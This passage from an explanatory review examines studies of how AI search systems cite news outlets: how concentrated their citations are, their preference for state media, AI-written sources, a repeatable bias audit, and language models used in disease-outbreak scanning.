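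The questions are mostly in English. English-language outlets make up 27% of the news sites in the citation data and receive 40% of the traffic but 62% of the citations. The skew toward English doesn't explain all of the extra concentration, because citations were also more concentrated than traffic in 14 of the 16 countries with mainly English-language outlets.

The number of prompts also differs between systems. Ahrefs' *Brand Radar* page lists about 264 million monthly prompts for AI Overviews and about 14 million each for ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. More prompts give rarely cited outlets more chances to appear, which could make AI Overviews' citations look less concentrated than they would in a smaller sample. The difference between Gemini and ChatGPT must have another cause, since they have about the same number of prompts.

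The study can miss an important kind of skew, reliance on a few international outlets, because it assigns each outlet to one country. If a chatbot answered every question about Kenya from Reuters, those citations would count towards Reuters' home country, and the figure for Kenya would not change. The ratios therefore measure concentration only within each country's own press.

Traffic is also an imperfect baseline. People reach news sites through bookmarks, apps and social media as well as search, and ordinary search results may be just as concentrated as AI citations. Comparing search results with AI citations for the same questions would show whether AI had made the concentration worse.

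As a check, Carragher and Carley used AI Search Arena, a public dataset of questions that people put to pairs of AI search systems to compare their answers. Citations of news outlets were again more concentrated than traffic, but the dataset covers far fewer countries. Small samples can also raise the HHI by chance. If a system is equally likely to cite any of three outlets, the true HHI is 3,333, but the expected HHI of a sample of ten citations is 3,333 + (10,000 − 3,333)/10 = 4,000, which is 1.2 times the true value. Carragher and Carley recommend treating their AI findings as hypotheses for later studies to test.

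### State media and the language of the question

About 40% of the questions in AI Search Arena are not in English. Carragher and Carley selected questions users had asked in their country's national language and counted citations of that country's outlets. State-controlled outlets received 1.01 times as many citations as their traffic would predict, while commercial outlets with a similar share of traffic received 0.61 times as many. Relative to traffic, the systems therefore cited state media about 1.65 times as often as comparable commercial media.

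This is a preference for state media over similar commercial outlets, not necessarily over the press as a whole. In Russia, for example, state outlets received 0.78 times the citations their traffic predicted, while the matched commercial outlets received 0.64 times.

State-controlled media received 16.7% of the citations of these outlets when the question was in the country's language and 6.0% when it was in English. Answers to the English questions from Ahrefs showed no preference for state media, even among outlets that publish in other languages.

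Most of the evidence comes from Russia and China, which account for 391 of the 426 state-media citations in the ten countries the study lists separately. Ukraine's single citation was 87 times the expected number, while Hungary and Brazil had none. When the researchers gave each country equal weight, the preference was not statistically significant.

People who write in Russian also tend to ask different questions from people who write in English. A question about a Russian ministry's announcement might reasonably lead to a state news agency. Asking each system the same questions in both languages would separate the effect of language from that of subject. Access could matter too, because reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. Commercial outlets may also be harder to reach than state outlets, which often have less need to charge readers.

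A system that cites state media exactly in proportion to traffic can still have unrepresentative sources. If a government has closed independent newspapers, state media's share of traffic reflects that decision, and the system will reproduce the skew.

### Why concentration measures disagree

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, used the same AI Search Arena data, which dates from March to May 2025. The answers contained 366,087 citations, 9% of them to news outlets. The table covers these news citations, but its last column includes only the roughly four fifths that had quality ratings.

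| Provider | Share going to the 20 most cited outlets | Gini index | Different outlets cited | High-quality outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 67.3% | 0.83 | 707 | 96.2% |
| Google | 31.9% | 0.69 | 881 | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 28.5% | 0.77 | 1,430 | 89.7% |

The Gini index measures inequality from 0, when every cited outlet receives the same number of citations, to nearly 1, when one outlet receives almost all of them. By this measure, Perplexity's citations are more concentrated than Google's, although its top 20 outlets receive a smaller share. Perplexity cites many more outlets only once or twice, which raises its index.

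The HHI and the top 20 outlets' share of citations are better guides than the Gini index to how much a system depends on a few outlets. For example, if a system cites two outlets ten times each, its Gini index is 0 and its HHI is 5,000. If it then cites eight more outlets once each, its HHI falls to about 2,650, but its Gini index rises to 0.51, which makes the system look more concentrated even though it draws on more sources.

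OpenAI's models had the most concentrated citations on both of Yang's measures, with Reuters supplying 22.8% of their news citations. In Carragher and Carley's study, however, ChatGPT's ratio was well below Gemini's. The two studies used different questions and dates. Carragher and Carley's country-by-country design may also explain much of the disagreement, because heavy use of Reuters raises the HHI of only one country in their data but affects all of Yang's.

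Yang also found that left-leaning outlets received 14.5% to 26.3% of news citations, depending on the provider, while right-leaning outlets received at most 1.2%. These labels are based on whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared an outlet's articles on Twitter, so they are unreliable for foreign media. For example, the Chinese portal Sina and the Russian business site RBC count as left-leaning.

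### AI-written sources

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) looked at all kinds of sources, not only news. They entered 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment into the websites of four AI search systems, leaving out questions specific to other countries. They then ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classified about 16% of the pages as AI-written.

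| System | Gini index of cited sites | AI-written pages |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.648 | 7.3% |
| Gemini | 0.595 | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 0.563 | 9.4% |
| Copilot | 0.492 | 27.8% |

Copilot spread its citations most evenly and cited the largest share of AI-written pages, while ChatGPT ranked lowest on both measures. Gemini and Perplexity don't fit this pattern, and four systems are too few to establish a general relationship between the two.

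The 25 most cited sites received 23.8% of all citations but contained only 2.9% of the AI-written pages. Most of the other AI-written pages were on sites that the AI systems rarely cited, so using a wider range of sources can bring in more machine-written text.

The detector probably missed some AI-written pages. It made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts, but it failed to flag 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. The researchers also couldn't extract text from about 27% of the cited pages, many of which were PDFs or videos. If official reports were common among the PDFs, the share of AI-written material in all citations could be lower than 16%. The audit didn't check the pages' claims, so it doesn't show how many of the AI-written pages were inaccurate.

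### Reliable sources or a wider range

Concentration may help if the most cited outlets are also the most reliable. The OpenAI models in Yang's data fit this argument, since they relied most heavily on a few outlets and had the highest share of high-quality ones. A system that cited every flood blog equally would have a lower HHI but might give worse answers.

However, an outlet with a good rating may not have covered the event in question. Reuters may report accurately on a flood in a capital city and publish nothing about one in a remote village. English Wikipedia is generally reliable too, but it was the wrong source for the Hindi news questions in Suzgun and colleagues' test.

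Copied reports also complicate the comparison. If a system cites the original Reuters report instead of ten reprints, its citations will look more concentrated even though it has lost no information.

To separate quality from breadth, researchers would need questions about many places, with answers known from evidence outside the news, such as river gauges or official damage surveys. They could give the same model three sets of documents for each question:

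- articles from the few most cited outlets;
- articles from a much wider range of outlets;
- the wider range, without copied or unreliable pages.

If only the third set improved answers about neglected places, breadth would help only with better filtering. If neither wider set improved them, the main outlets would be enough for those questions. In the controlled tests, balancing the documents made models' answers less one-sided, but accuracy could not be measured because the test questions had no settled answers.

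Citation counts can't replace such an experiment, because a system can misreport a good article or cite a poor page for a true statement. According to Yang, a 2025 study by Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai found that Microsoft's Copilot relied heavily on professional news outlets but often summarised them wrongly or credited the wrong source. Copilot also favoured British and American sources in every language the study tested.

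Users' choices don't show which answers are better sourced either. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, Yang found no significant link between the quality of the outlets and which answer users preferred.

Citations also do not show why a system favours certain outlets. The cause could be the search index, the ranking of results, the model's choice among them, commercial agreements, or publishers blocking crawlers. Models from the same company cited very similar outlets in Yang's data, which suggests that shared search tools or company-wide decisions matter more than the individual model. Records of the pages each system found but did not cite would help test this, but companies rarely release them.

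### Repeating an audit on fresh news

An audit can go out of date when a company changes its model or search tools. *GPF-LIVENEWS* (Haque, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit that researchers can repeat on new articles from the BBC and Reuters. The audit gives a model an article's headline and short description, then asks how the news affects a person from a stated group, such as a student, a Muslim or a rural American. There are 42 groups and seven kinds of question, which makes 294 prompts per article.

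For each kind of question, the researchers compared the answers for groups within the same category, such as religion. The main score is the average distance between pairs of answers, where 0 means no measured difference. They tested 23 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on four batches of news.

Answers differed most when the question asked which actions or policies would affect the person's life, with an average score of 0.072. They also differed more between groups defined by gender or sexuality (0.070) than between political groups (0.039). Some models were much steadier than others across the four batches. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.031 with a standard deviation of 0.004, while Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.073 with a standard deviation of 0.041.

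Answers can differ without being biased, since a change in student loans affects students more than pensioners. Haque and colleagues also instructed the models to describe the effects on each group and avoid generic statements, which encourages differences. They call the score semantic, but their settings specify TF-IDF, a method that compares which words two texts use. Two answers with the same meaning but different wording would therefore count as different.

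The variation between batches could come from changes in the news or in the model's behaviour. Repeating a few old articles in every batch would help to tell these causes apart. The audit includes a comparison with neutral labels such as "Group A", which could show how much the form of the prompt matters, but the main results include no figures for it.

Haque and colleagues present high scores as a reason for human review, not as proof of unfairness. The audit doesn't check factual accuracy, and because it uses two English-language news sources, it can't measure how a model handles events that neither covers.

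### Language models in disease surveillance

Public-health agencies search world news for early signs of outbreaks, and uneven coverage could leave them with little warning from some countries. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UK Health Security Agency uses language models for this work. The models scan articles from GDELT, a project that collects news in more than 100 languages. They remove duplicate reports and summarise which disease or symptom each article mentions, where and when.

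It is unclear whether UKHSA does this routinely. One of the review's authors works at the agency, but the review later describes it as "experimenting" with the technique. UKHSA's *How we are pioneering artificial intelligence applications in public health* (2025) presents three example projects, none involving scanning world news. The agency's *Epidemic intelligence scanning process* describes scientists checking a World Health Organization platform every weekday, along with about 50 other sources. The platform automatically translates articles and sorts them by disease.

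The published test that Miles and colleagues cite is much narrower than a working surveillance system. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Public Health Classification and Extraction Tasks*, Harris, Laurence and colleagues (2024) asked 11 models to classify 353 GDELT headlines that might refer to bird flu. Ten models classified 90% to 97% of them correctly. The other, Flan-T5, scored 44%, largely because it failed to give its answers in the required format.

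Harris and colleagues don't break down the main results by country or language, so these averages could hide poor performance on news from some countries. The test also began with headlines that GDELT had already collected, so it couldn't count outbreaks that no newspaper had reported.

In a separate test, the models had to identify people's country of birth from the birthplace they had written on British medical registration forms. They were right in 82% to 93% of cases. Ordinary matching software had failed on these entries, often because people gave a town without a country or misspelled a name. News reports can present similar problems, and an error could assign an outbreak to the wrong country.

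Published checks of performance by language are rare. Cai and colleagues developed a method for matching news articles to disasters and attacks, and tested it in Spanish and French as well as English. They gave the model the text in its original language with a question in English, and found that this worked well for both Spanish and French. The result is encouraging for widely used European languages, but it is little evidence of how well the method works in the many other languages that GDELT covers.

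In a newer project, Paudyal, Deschinkel and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 to look for animal-disease outbreaks in more than 85,000 news articles from 28 European countries, published between 2021 and 2026. Official systems typically record such outbreaks about two weeks after they begin. Comparing the model's alerts with those records country by country would show where it gave early warning and where it missed outbreaks.
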